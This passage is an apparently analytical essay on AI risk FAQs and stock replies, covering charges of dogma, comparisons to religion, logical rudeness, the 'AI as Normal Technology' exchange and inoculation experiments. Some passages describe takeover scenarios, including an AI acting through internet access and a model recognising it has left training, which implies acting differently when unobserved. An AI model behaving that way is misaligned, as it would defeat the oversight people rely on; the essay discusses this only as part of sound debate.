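The replies in an FAQ are often no more independent than the objections. Sigal Samuel's 2025 essay for Vox, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, explains why this makes them hard to assess. Samuel had been reading Yudkowsky and Soares alongside writers who consider AI a normal technology, as important as electricity but manageable with research and regulation. Each side seemed convincing in turn, like the drawing that can look like a rabbit or a duck. Samuel is trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to compare an argument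 with its counterargument, but here could hardly keep both in mind.

Samuel concludes that these are two worldviews, each made of assumptions, values, and ways of interpreting evidence and making predictions. Because the parts fit together, an outsider can find the whole story plausible without noticing that one part is faulty. The accusation in the title is only against the "doomers", but Samuel describes the "normalist" side as a worldview too.

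A reader could find every entry in an FAQ convincing and still end up wrong if the entries share a false assumption. Suppose that ten replies all assume that training cannot give an AI the goals its makers want. The replies may then succeed or fail together, depending on whether that assumption is true. A reader who finds all ten convincing has seen the same assumption used ten times, and should be no more confident than the evidence for it allows.

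The policies can depend on the same assumptions. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the strict chip monitoring that Yudkowsky and Soares propose follows from very specific beliefs. One is that the danger will come from a single superintelligent AI that other systems can't monitor or counter. A slightly different story about how AI takes over would suggest different research and laws. The review complains that the book mostly hurries past these beliefs.

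Interlocking ideas are not a fault in themselves. Newton used the same law of gravity to explain the tides, the moon's orbit and the fall of an apple, and explaining all three made the law stronger. But scientists could check each of those explanations separately, while several replies in an AI risk FAQ concern a superintelligence that nobody can yet observe.

A reader can take both stories seriously, but the rabbit-and-duck comparison also suggests that they must choose one. Samuel reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds of catastrophe at 99.5% and that Soares puts them above 95%, so those two have nearly chosen. Many people are somewhere in between, and someone who puts the risk at 20% can ask what evidence would favour one story over the other.

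### Catechisms and apocalypses

Some critics go further and compare belief in the risk thesis to religion. The FAQ format makes the comparison easy because a catechism is also a list of fixed questions and answers, often learned by heart. However, a teacher asks the questions in a catechism to check that a pupil knows the doctrine, whereas the questions in an FAQ are supposed to come from people who doubt it. With both, learners may remember the words and forget the reasons, so that only "a few phrases retained by rote" remain, as Mill wrote of old creeds. That would be a fault in how people hold the belief, which could still be true, just as children who memorize their multiplication tables without understanding them still learn correct answers.

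Most of the comparisons concern what believers expect to happen. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an undergraduate's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes its main parallel from the scholar Robert Geraci. Early Jews and Christians who felt out of place in the world expected God to end history and raise them in glorious new bodies. Geraci found similar hopes in popular books on robotics, except that evolution replaced God and people would upload their minds into machines. The student is 95% sure that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious ones and should be considered at least somewhat less credible as a result, but is unsure how much less.

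Geraci's parallel fits AI's enthusiasts better than it fits people who expect AI to kill them. *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (Kahn, 2026) applies the comparison to Elon Musk, who predicted that money won't matter in 2036. Still, the two groups overlap. Yudkowsky told Samuel that superintelligence is humanity's only real hope of colonising the galaxies, if someone learns to align it first.

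*The AI Apocalypse*, published by the Social Science Research Council, draws a much stronger conclusion. Thelot argues that the predicted catastrophe is "no different than the ones of yesteryears", so the warnings matter less for policy than as a sign of "repressed ancient anxieties".

This follows only if true warnings of extinction look less like prophecy than false ones do, and mostly they wouldn't. Anyone who correctly foresaw that a technology would kill everybody would have to say that the end was near, that most people were ignoring it, and that there was still time to change course. An astronomer who had found a huge asteroid heading for Earth would say the same. If these features are equally common in true and false warnings, their likelihood ratio is 1, and they aren't evidence for or against a warning.

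The poor record of past predictions is better evidence. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor lists a century of expected technological dooms, from bombing to overpopulation. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in the early 1930s that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, but Europe rebuilt after that war. Landau-Taylor thinks people want such stories more often than real events justify them, which is a good reason to give a new one a low probability at first. Currier (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, quotes the Guardian's reviewer, who recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

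But nobody can look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, as the student points out, so every such prediction that people can look back on has failed, however great the danger was. This excuse doesn't cover the famines and collapses that forecasters expected in the 1970s, because survivors could have confirmed them. Nor does it cover the date in Yudkowsky's forecast, since nanotechnology of that kind didn't exist by 2010. Even so, a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right", as the Guardian's reviewer observes. Landau-Taylor likewise says that each prediction deserves evaluation on its technical merits.

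The student also proposes a test unrelated to religion, which is to compare how accurate different experts' past predictions were. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming, and ten matched the observed rate. AI researchers, by contrast, had a history of promising too much, as when Japan's $850 million Fifth Generation project ended in disappointment in 1992. The test is good, but the AI example is less convincing now because machines have since become very capable, and the missed deadlines are little evidence of whether they will be dangerous.

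People who take the risk seriously have a reply to the comparison with religion. According to a passage in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a LessWrong post, if AI really will improve itself explosively, the right concepts for describing this won't look much like old religious fears, even if controlling the AI would let people fulfil some very old fantasies. The passage also suggests that Yudkowsky had to found a subculture partly because newcomers kept comparing the idea to religion. That may be true, but a community formed to correct that reaction could easily stop listening to people who have it for good reasons.

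### Whether belief has hardened

There is evidence that supporters of the risk thesis engage with critics, disagree with one another and accept corrections, which one would not expect if the thesis had become a dogma.

80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that takes the risk very seriously, made a video about Yudkowsky and Soares's book and published a page of sources for it. The page lists critiques of the book and, under a separate heading, critiques of its authors. Two of the three entries under that heading, by Steven Byrnes and Quintin Pope, attack the use of evolution as an analogy for AI training, on which the book relies. These links are far down the page, below a newsletter form and job leads, so many viewers probably never see them. Still, the page lets people hear objections from those who believe them, as Mill asked.

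FAQ writers have also accepted corrections. In the comments under *Singularity FAQ*, an early list on LessWrong, the writer answered a reader's complaints with replies such as "Fixed", "I disagree" and "Changed to 'might'", then asked for more. Most of these changes seem to have been small, although replacing a flat assertion with "might" can matter a good deal.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the *Superintelligence FAQ*, challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake, as Pinker recounts in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Pinker declined, arguing that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and made his case in print instead. A debate would have supplied the eager opponent that Mill wanted, though Pinker has a point, since audiences often reward the quicker speaker.

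Believers also disagree widely about how likely the catastrophe is. Alexander's estimates range from one in five to one in three. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction this decade above 10%. One sympathetic *Book Review* on LessWrong accepts the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title with "probably" added before "dies".

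These gaps are larger in odds than they look in percentages. Yudkowsky's 99.5% is odds of 199 to 1, while Alexander's figures are odds of between 1 to 4 and 1 to 2. Moving from Alexander's position to Yudkowsky's would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least about 400. The ten objections from the earlier calculation, which lowered a reader's estimate from 80% to 30%, would lower Yudkowsky's only to about 95%. He could weigh every one of them correctly and still sound to outsiders as if nothing could change his mind.

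Surveys provide little evidence that thinking about AI risk makes people certain. Currier quotes another passage from the Guardian's review, which describes a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Some of the difference may be because worried people think about the risk more.

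Other evidence points towards a closed discussion. Newport complains that when the interviewer Ezra Klein asked Yudkowsky about critics who thought AI progress was stalling, Yudkowsky answered, "I had to tell these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn." Newport takes this to mean that only the original believers may join the discussion. The reply could equally have been a tired joke, and events have gone against those critics, but it gave listeners no argument against the critics' view.

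Critics who do reach the community can meet a harsh response. When someone shared Landau Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on LessWrong, one commenter called its section on forecasting among the worst things they had heard from a writer they respected a lot. The commenter expected advanced AI to take longer than many others there did, and objected to the reasoning rather than the conclusion. The comments alone don't show whether the harshness came from dogmatism or from a bad argument.

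In 2023, a commenter called Raemon wrote under *Superintelligence FAQ* that it was still the introduction he gave to laymen, but that he wished there were a more up-to-date one. About ten months later there was still none that he preferred, and another reader called this "a red flag". The reader asked why nobody had written a better introduction if recruitment mattered so much to people worried about AI, and suggested that they might have struggled because the case was weak.

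Raemon gave a more ordinary explanation. He said people had written many similar things, including the site that became AISafety.info, but he liked Alexander's prose, and writing something as good from scratch takes a lot of skill. This is plausible. A missing introduction is also weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares have since published a book with a supplement.

The reader's better point was that Alexander's FAQ hardly addressed whether an intelligent AI would become an agent. They had already read another introduction, *AGI safety from first principles*, which argues that intelligence alone will not make an AI an agent, because training has to select for agency. They found it far more cautious than the FAQ. So a more careful version of the argument already existed, but newcomers were still getting the older, bolder one.

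A third commenter tried to help by comparing AI to chess computers, which no human can now beat. The reader agreed that people would lose a conflict with superintelligent AI but asked why there would be a conflict. The commenter answered that the world is full of adversarial relationships. The reader called that answer the weakest possible argument, since the world is also full of cooperation. The commenter admitted to being "no connoisseur" of which explanations are convincing and said they had long "taken it for granted" that AI could be smarter than people and dangerous to them.

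That is very close to what Mill meant by a dead dogma. The commenter may well have been right about AI, but could not give a newcomer a good reason to think so. But one commenter can't represent a whole community, and Raemon was still looking for a better explanation in the same thread.

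## The case for writing stock replies

The commenter who couldn't explain to a newcomer why people and superintelligent AI would come into conflict might have done better by linking to a good written answer. If nobody has written one, newcomers have to rely on whatever explanation the believer they ask can improvise.

### A sentence to ask, pages to answer

Another LessWrong commenter wanted a canonical answer to a question that occasionally came up: people have always compared the mind to their latest machine, such as the steam engine, so why worry now that they compare it to a computer? The answer had to work for somebody who owns a smartphone but has no concept of computation. One person suggested talking about agents instead, since everyone understands an intelligent adversary, and thought the full answer lay in the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the claim that one general kind of machine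 can carry out any step-by-step calculation. The commenter had already tried explaining Church–Turing to somebody, without success.

Objections are usually much shorter than answers. In a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski described a brilliant former roommate who did nothing but lie around, smoke and play *World of Warcraft*. He suggested that a superintelligent AI might be just as lazy. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), which answers 22 arguments, takes three paragraphs to answer this one. It agrees that people are not maximizers and that engineers may be able to build AI with limited ambitions. But it argues that companies profit from systems that solve more problems faster, and that the mathematics behind AI mostly describes agents that maximize something, so somebody would have to work out how to specify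 a limited task.

The monthly threads for basic questions about AGI safety, which supply AISafety.info with material, spread the work of writing answers among many people. The organisers ask people to make each answer slightly fuller than the question requires, so that it also covers similar questions. They also suggest linking to an existing answer and improving it.

In one thread, somebody asked why people who fear AI say so little about how it would destroy the world. One person replied that he had started a story about this two years earlier but never finished it, and offered a group video call instead. Others mentioned viruses, malware and nanobots. A computational physicist objected that nobody could design nanobots without extensive experiments, and guessed that people would need decades to make useful ones, if it was possible at all. Another participant thought that in that case a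 superintelligence might need six months, or five years or more. Somebody else noted how many people ask this question and asked what was missing from an existing written answer. Such an answer needs the physicist's objection, which an editor would lose by copying only the reply about nanobots.

People also ask harder questions in the threads. One participant, passing on doubts from professors, asked how a model could tell that it had left training, since this seemed to require a memory of everything it had seen. Someone replied that the model only has to recognise what training looks like, and that the difference would be obvious once it was emailing a real company's employees.

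A good stock reply can save a lot of time. According to *The story of Skeptical Science*, readers view some of that site's replies to climate sceptics more than 50,000 times a month. If each view replaced a five-minute conversation with a scientist, one page would save over 4,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about 26 people. Most of those readers would never have asked a scientist, though, so without the page many would have had no answer.

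The effort saved justifies writing answers down, but bad answers spread as easily as good ones. Answers also need updating. Cegłowski asked how people who can't build a secure webcam could program ethics into an AI if they get only one chance. MIRI replied in 2017 that this was a good reason not to try, and that a reasonable plan would avoid any need to get everything right the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's co-founder and president, insist in their 2025 book that the methods must work on the first try. On this point they are now closer to Cegłowski than to the 2017 reply that a supporter might have memorised.

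### Whether critics owe an answer to the answers

Defenders also think that anyone who tells an audience to ignore a warning about extinction has a duty to find out how the people giving the warning have answered the usual objections. In a response to Cegłowski on LessWrong, one writer complained that his talk collected arguments without considering the counterarguments. As a test, the writer asked whether Cegłowski would have given the same talk if Nick Bostrom, whose book he was attacking, had been in the audience with an hour to prepare a reply and the chance to deliver it.

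MIRI praised Cegłowski for setting out Bostrom's argument as six premises, starting with the fact that minds exist. But his sixth premise was that an AI would want to improve itself whatever its goals were. As MIRI points out, Bostrom claims only that self-improvement, if feasible, would be a useful step towards many goals. A lazy roommate is a counterexample only to Cegłowski's version, and Bostrom could have explained this in a minute.

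The second half of the talk would have been harder for Bostrom to answer. Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who make an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming. Listeners can examine the visitors' arguments (the "inside view") or notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison (the "outside view"). He recommends the outside view as a check on clever people, so a clever reply from Bostrom would hardly have helped. He also retells Bostrom's scenario as the story of a robot comedian so funny that humanity dies laughing, and openly says he is using a caricature to "vaccinate" people against the idea. Critics accuse AI risk FAQs of vaccinating readers against objections in the same way.

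MIRI answers that a useful counterargument should be less persuasive against true claims than against false ones. A critic can call someone a clown whether they say that 2 + 2 = 4 or that 2 + 2 = 5, so the insult has a likelihood ratio of 1, as defined earlier. Only the second claim, however, implies that 0 = 1. MIRI also imagines the agronomist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. Someone taking the outside view would have dismissed him, because hardly anyone in history could credibly make that claim.

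This is a good answer for readers who can judge the arguments. Cegłowski worried about those who can't, and counted himself among them, because radio shows about UFOs used to terrify him on the drive home. He cited Scott Alexander's account of reading crackpot histories and finding each one convincing, then finding each rebuttal convincing too. If a reader would be persuaded by 90% of cases for true ideas and 80% of cases for false ones, being persuaded is weak evidence that an idea is true (a likelihood ratio of only 1.125), so a longer FAQ won't help that reader much.

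MIRI's reply ends with something that few FAQs offer, a list of five propositions whose loss would make its writer much more sympathetic to Cegłowski:

- An AI can grow in power without growing in benevolence.
- Other things being equal, more computational ability brings more power.
- It can also feed a loop of self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
- There are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that approximately maximize whatever objective they are given.
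- It is easier to build a general problem solver without empathy than with it.

Katja Grace disputes the fourth with her argument about weak pseudo-agents, so her readers can see where her argument would matter to MIRI. They couldn't learn this from PauseAI's entry on goals. PauseAI would also do badly on the LessWrong test if Grace were in the audience.

Answering a named critic makes this sort of care easier. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes the AI researcher François Chollet passage by passage, so readers can compare each answer with his own words. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* calls Ernest Davis's article one of the more substantive critiques its writer has seen, and also corrects several places where Davis overstated Bostrom's claims. Sunstein (2026), in *The Ethics of Argument (with special reference to the Rapoport Rules)*,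 discusses a stricter code of conduct, under which critics should first state an argument vividly and charitably, and say what they accept in it and have learned from it. When an FAQ author writes both the objections and the answers, there is no critic to credit and no original text for readers to check.

### Silence as evasion, answers as dogma

Defenders can fairly complain that they are criticized both for lacking answers and for having them. Andreessen took the lack of answers to his questions as a sign that belief in AI risk was unscientific. Cegłowski found it suspicious that believers had so many answers and could "argue you into the ground". Barnett and colleagues open their essay by complaining that there is "no standard argument to respond to", while other critics object that believers recite standard arguments.

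These are mostly different people, and one critic doesn't have to answer for another. But no single critic can count both silence and an answer against the risk thesis. Suppose that defenders of a sound thesis would produce a respectable-looking answer to a given objection 90% of the time, and defenders of an unsound one 80% of the time. Then:

an answer: 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125

silence: 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5

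An answer is weak evidence for the thesis, and silence is somewhat stronger evidence against it. On these invented numbers, FAQ authors are right to write answers but shouldn't expect much credit just for having them.

The credit is small because almost anyone can produce an answer of some kind. *Rules Against Mock-Criticism* (2014), a chapter about Karl Popper's critics, argues that if unsatisfactory rebuttals and refutations count, every criticism is answerable and every thesis is refuted. The chapter therefore calls for standards that rule out the obviously unsatisfactory ones. Under such standards, a critic can still object to an answer but has to say what is wrong with it.

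### Logical rudeness

Philosophers use the term "logical rudeness" for answers that deal with the critic instead of the criticism. The term comes from Peter Suber's *Logical rudeness* (1987). Pw201's *Logical Rudeness*, on LessWrong's wiki, quotes Suber's list of types. The main one is applying a "theory of justified dismissal", which implies that anyone who disagrees must be mad or in error. Another is treating criticism as behaviour to explain rather than an argument to answer.

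Pilgrim, who studied under Suber, gives an extreme example in *Discovering Logical Rudeness*. Some philosophers believe that thinking is a disease. Anyone who argues with them has to think, which in their view confirms that the person is ill. By contrast, Pilgrim considers Kant logically polite. Kant attacked nearly all his predecessors and built a system meant to replace theirs, but nothing in it prevented anyone from arguing back, and many did.

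Suber doesn't conclude that a rude theory is false. Rudeness lets believers avoid changing their minds, but other people can still work out whether the theory is true and refute it if it isn't. Suber adds that ignoring critics for being rude is also rude. People should be free to hold even rude theories, but we also want debates to make progress, and Suber examines how these aims conflict.

A stock reply that answers an objection on its merits isn't rude in this sense, however often people reuse it. The LessWrong post about Dario comes much closer to being rude when it explains a sceptic's doubts as a need for "vision". So does Cegłowski's claim that arguments about superintelligence are hard to uproot because they appeal to religious instincts.

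Yudkowsky later stretched the term to cover other ways of wasting an opponent's effort. One way, according to Pw201, Yudkowsky and Nesov in a later version of *Logical Rudeness*, is to say "X because Y" and then, after somebody has gone to great trouble to disprove Y, to say that Y never mattered. Another is to ignore all the fossils biologists have dug up and demand a videotape of evolution. In Yudkowsky's own post, also titled *Logical Rudeness*, a believer starts with a God who answers prayers and retreats under pressure to the impersonal beauty of the universe, without admitting that anything has changed.

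A commenter on the essay linked to the wiki page and said that Barnett and colleagues insisted on empirical evidence alone, which Yudkowsky had "unsurprisingly" anticipated. Another commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable, so the case for expecting it has to be partly logical. They added that it is silly to answer a logical argument by saying there is no evidence. The person who shared the essay on the forum replied that, judging from podcasts, they would also like Yudkowsky and Soares to focus more on evidence.

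The accusation fits the essay poorly. Barnett and colleagues discuss the six cases that MIRI offered as evidence, then set the lack of evidence aside and argue that the comparison between evolution and AI training fails on theoretical grounds. For instance, they point out that evolution can alter only the genome, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a network. Somebody who demanded a videotape would not have argued this way. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret old claims when new evidence arrives, and such reinterpretation is a kind of rudeness by Yudkowsky's definition.

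The comment about anticipation is also a stock reply of the least useful kind. Its writer says that Yudkowsky foresaw the objection and provides a link, but doesn't explain why the objection fails. The second commenter gave a reason, which Barnett and colleagues could answer.

### Creationism and climate myths

Collections of stock replies can be very good. The TalkOrigins Archive has an index of creationist claims, each with a rebuttal and usually references. Its organisers consider most creationism a kind of folklore, so they arranged the index like a well-known catalogue of folk tales. They call it a guidepost and an introduction, and hope that readers will learn enough to explain the science instead of just parroting the page. The index's editor, Mark Isaak, also turned it into a book, *The Counter-Creationism Handbook*, which includes advice on what to do about claims that are not on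 the list.

Three consecutive entries in the TalkOrigins Archive answer the claims that evolution is a religion, that evolutionary theory has become sacrosanct, and that it requires as much faith as creationism. Biologists were right about evolution and still had to answer the charge of dogma, so the charge alone is hardly evidence against the AI risk thesis.

Skeptical Science's *Global Warming & Climate Change Myths* ranks objections by recent popularity, which the site's editors judge partly by how often an argument appears in online articles. Astronomy Notes counts more than 170 objections on the list. FAQ writers could rank questions the same way, so that readers would know the questions really are asked often. They could also copy the site's use of references, its permanent number for each entry and its advice against parroting.

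AI risk FAQ writers can't copy the settled evidence behind Skeptical Science's answers on climate. When somebody says that the sun is causing global warming, Skeptical Science can point to decades of measurements of the sun's output. Its *Climate Myths sorted by taxonomy* also has several entries for people who deny that climate scientists agree, including one about 500 scientists who supposedly refute the consensus. When somebody says that experts disagree about AI risk, an FAQ writer has to admit that they do, as PauseAI does in its FAQ.

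Calling objections "myths" would be a mistake for the same reason. The word marks them as false before readers have seen the answers, which is fair to the claim about the sun but would not be fair to Grace. Even without that word, a list of confident rebuttals may remind readers of Skeptical Science and lead them to assume the matter is equally settled.

Some objections to the risk thesis can be answered with facts, like some objections to climate science. Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would struggle to make people do what it wanted because it would have no body. MIRI replied that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers, hire freelancers and phone people. Anyone can check this, so an FAQ author can state it as flatly as Skeptical Science states facts about the sun. It is less certain whether an AI would use these means against people, and an honest entry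 on that question would have to be more tentative.

### The exchange over *AI as Normal Technology*

Sceptics also have to decide whether to answer objections one by one. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In their view, AI does good or harm when people put it to use, which takes time, so institutions have many chances to shape the result even if the technology improves quickly. In a note to readers, they say that they are stating a worldview, and that a point-by-point response to possible counterarguments would have made the paper "several times longer". Defenders of FAQs also point to how much work it takes to answer objections, but they see it as a reason to write the answers down once rather than leave them out.

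The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander wrote with his AI 2027 co-authors, takes the opposite course. They considered their whole body of work the strongest response but felt they owed readers "a more targeted" one, so they argued against six theses in turn. One was that superintelligence makes little sense because nobody can rank minds on a single scale. They answered with a spoof paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, even if it may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is.

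Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, thanked Alexander for a good-faith effort but said he mostly talked past them. They declined to reply point by point because they expected to talk past him too. For example, they had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander objected that there was no reason for evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor think people keep improving with better tools, including AI, so biology doesn't set the limit on human ability. They think the available data limits forecasting, and that good teams are already close to that limit.

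The two sides also disagreed about which disagreements mattered. Alexander thinks a great deal depends on whether AI will start improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned this because they think the main obstacles lie outside the AI and no improvement in its design would remove them. They conceded that they should have been much more explicit. They preferred moderated conversations, partly because it is easier to ask stupid questions in a private conversation that will be edited before publication. They had held eight to ten of these in a year.

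The AI 2027 team answered six theses, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought the response mostly missed the points the disagreement depends on. Because Alexander had quoted particular claims, however, Narayanan and Kapoor could show where they thought he had misread them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's choice left readers to work out the answers for themselves, and some got them wrong. Some thought "normal" meant mundane. Others came to like the essay more when GPT-5 disappointed them, although its argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down.

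Declining to go point by point also left a factual dispute open. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, as evidence that AI spreads fast even in cautious professions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys may have asked different questions or reached different doctors. Readers could have learned from a direct reply which figure to rely on.

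Even a published reply helps only those who find it. In 2026, a LessWrong user posted *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a new critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. A commenter praised the post but regretted that it seemed to repeat Alexander's reply. The user agreed that there was a great deal of overlap and explained that they hadn't seen Alexander's reply until after publishing their own.

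## What experiments show about answering objections in advance

Critics of AI risk FAQs say that people who have read a prepared reply to an objection are less willing to consider that objection later, while defenders think those people are simply better informed. Psychologists have run experiments on answering objections since the 1950s, on subjects from toothbrushing to climate change, and Scott Alexander ran one on AI risk in 2016.

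### McGuire's health beliefs

The psychologist William McGuire compared someone whose beliefs nobody has ever attacked to a person raised in a germ-free environment. The believer is confident but has no practice defending those beliefs, so a strong attack can do a lot of damage. If so, a weak version of the opposing case, presented with its refutation, should work like a vaccine. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire tested this on 168 students at the University of Illinois.

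McGuire chose four beliefs that almost all students accepted: that everyone should have a chest X-ray each year, that penicillin has greatly benefited mankind, that people should brush their teeth after every meal, and that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. For a typical belief, the experiment went like this:

1. The students heard a cover story, that they were trying out a test of analytic thinking for choosing government officials.
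2. They read that the belief was obviously true but that one occasionally heard misguided attacks on it. This was the threat. The text then briefly mentioned two counterarguments, for example that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors.
3. The rest of the text, about 600 words in all, refuted both counterarguments in detail.
4. The students read an attack of the same length, which developed two counterarguments as strongly as possible. Some students got the two they had just seen refuted. Others got new ones, for example that check-ups encourage hypochondria and lead people with symptoms to wait for their next appointment.
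5. They marked how far they agreed with the belief on a 15-point scale.

For comparison, McGuire gave some students a text that only supported the belief, some both kinds of text, and some the attack alone. Students who read neither a defence nor an attack averaged 12.44. The others ended up here:

| Read before the attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|
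| Nothing | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutations only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments and refutations | 11.51 | 11.25 |

The attack alone lowered students' scores by 2.5 points. Refuting the same arguments beforehand prevented almost 90% of that drop, but refuting different arguments prevented practically none of it. Reading supporting arguments as well as refutations prevented about half of the drop from new arguments. Many AI risk FAQs use a similar combination. ControlAI, for instance, argues that the risk is real before it answers six common questions.

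McGuire gave other students the refutation after the attack, and it worked just as well (12.31, against 12.16 when it came first). So the refutation's effect did not depend on coming first, which fits Thomas Kelly's view that the order of evidence should not matter. But the attack and refutation took place in one session, and a refutation might work less well a month after the attack.

Before any attack, the supporting text had made students surest of the belief, raising their rating to 13.48, but it gave them little protection against the attack that followed. Someone who measures only how convinced people feel after reading an FAQ therefore learns little about how they will respond to a critic.

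McGuire told the students afterwards that he had prepared the texts as propaganda, without necessarily following the evidence. Doctors have since stopped recommending yearly chest X-rays for everyone, so at least one of the beliefs he protected was one that people were right to give up later. He also warned against applying all his results to controversial beliefs, whose holders already know that they need to defend them. Few newcomers to AI risk have a belief about it that nobody has ever challenged, though supporters who work in an office where everybody agrees may come closer to having one.

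### Arguments that nobody mentioned

Readers should be less persuaded by an objection after an FAQ author has refuted it well, but they have no such reason to resist objections the author never mentioned. Resistance to new objections is therefore better evidence for the critics' charge than resistance to the refuted ones.

Unusually, McGuire found no such protection from refutations alone. Two other experiments had found it, including one with Demetrios Papageorgis that is summarized in the University of Florida's *Inoculation and prebunking*. In those experiments, two days or a week had passed between the refutation and the attack. McGuire suggested that people need this time to think of their own arguments.

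Later research is mostly consistent with the other experiments. In a 2010 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, John Banas and Stephen Rains found that refuting arguments in advance protected people equally well against those arguments and against different ones. Compared with no treatment, inoculation increased resistance by about 0.43 standard deviations. If resistance is normally distributed, about two thirds of inoculated people would resist more than the average person without inoculation.

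The protection can extend to other topics. *Examining the "Blanket of Protection" Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) reports an experiment that inoculated people on one topic and then attacked their attitudes on three others. On two of the three, inoculated participants changed their attitudes less than the control group did, apparently because they argued back more in their own minds.

Critics fear roughly this effect, in which a supporter learns answers to six objections and then resists a seventh that nobody has answered. But the supporter may have a good reason to resist. According to the theory, as Fransen (2023) describes it, a weakened counterargument motivates people to come up with arguments for their own position, and some of those arguments may be sound. A scale that records only how much people's opinions changed can't distinguish someone who found a flaw in the seventh objection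 from someone who stopped listening.

It is also unclear whether the threat works as McGuire thought, since Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened. An FAQ author may be able to inoculate readers without alarming them about sceptics.

Banas and Rains also found that the protection held up over moderate delays but declined after about two weeks. In an abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues report five experiments on how protection against misinformation fades. According to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, memory was the main predictor of whether the protection lasted. After one video, a reminder designed to refresh memory preserved the full effect for 30 days. In the experiment with a text, people who got a reminder were still protected after 30 days, but their advantage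 over those who got none could have been due to chance.

Someone who reads an AI risk FAQ once will therefore probably lose much of any protection it gave them within weeks. But a supporter who repeats its replies to other people is reminded of them each time.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Much recent inoculation research concerns misinformation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes inoculations that rebut particular claims from those that teach people to spot general techniques, such as emotional manipulation. AI risk FAQs mostly rebut particular claims, whereas the best-known inoculation games and videos teach people to spot techniques.

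Researchers in this field have had to separate better judgement from mere suspicion. Suppose someone sees ten true headlines and ten false ones, and rejects as false six of the false ones and three of the true ones. After an inoculation, they reject eight of the false ones. If they still reject only three true ones, they have become better at telling the two apart. If they now reject five true ones, they have mostly become more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a statistical method first used for problems such as reading radar screens, measures these two changes separately.

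*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos made people better at distinguishing reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found a small improvement in judging credibility (0.20 standard deviations) and no reliable effect on people's willingness to share misinformation.

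Results for one popular game, *Bad News*, are less encouraging. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Indian participants were no better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing, and most earlier studies of the game had found no improvement either. An earlier re-analysis had found that players became more inclined to call headlines false, but the new experiment reproduced this only when the headlines came in the same order as in the original study. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, suspicion alone can look like a benefit if the wrong items are selected.

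*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* is the closest of these experiments to the dispute over FAQs. Participants judged true and false statements that supported either climate action or delay. An inoculation that focused on accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements supporting delay. They judged the other three kinds, including true statements supporting delay, about as well as people without the inoculation.

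A defender of AI risk FAQs could hope for the same result, but nobody can check whether Katja Grace is right about weak pseudo-agents the way researchers can check a statement about the climate.

### Objections with and without answers

Another group of experiments compares one-sided messages, which give only the case for a claim, with two-sided messages, which also mention opposing arguments. Mike Allen in 1991 and Daniel O'Keefe in 1999 each pooled such experiments and found that refuting the opposing arguments persuades people more than ignoring them. Mentioning the arguments without refuting them has no such advantage.

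An FAQ author who wants to persuade therefore has a practical reason to give real answers. PauseAI gives up this persuasive advantage when it offers only a link in response to the question of whether a pause could backfire.

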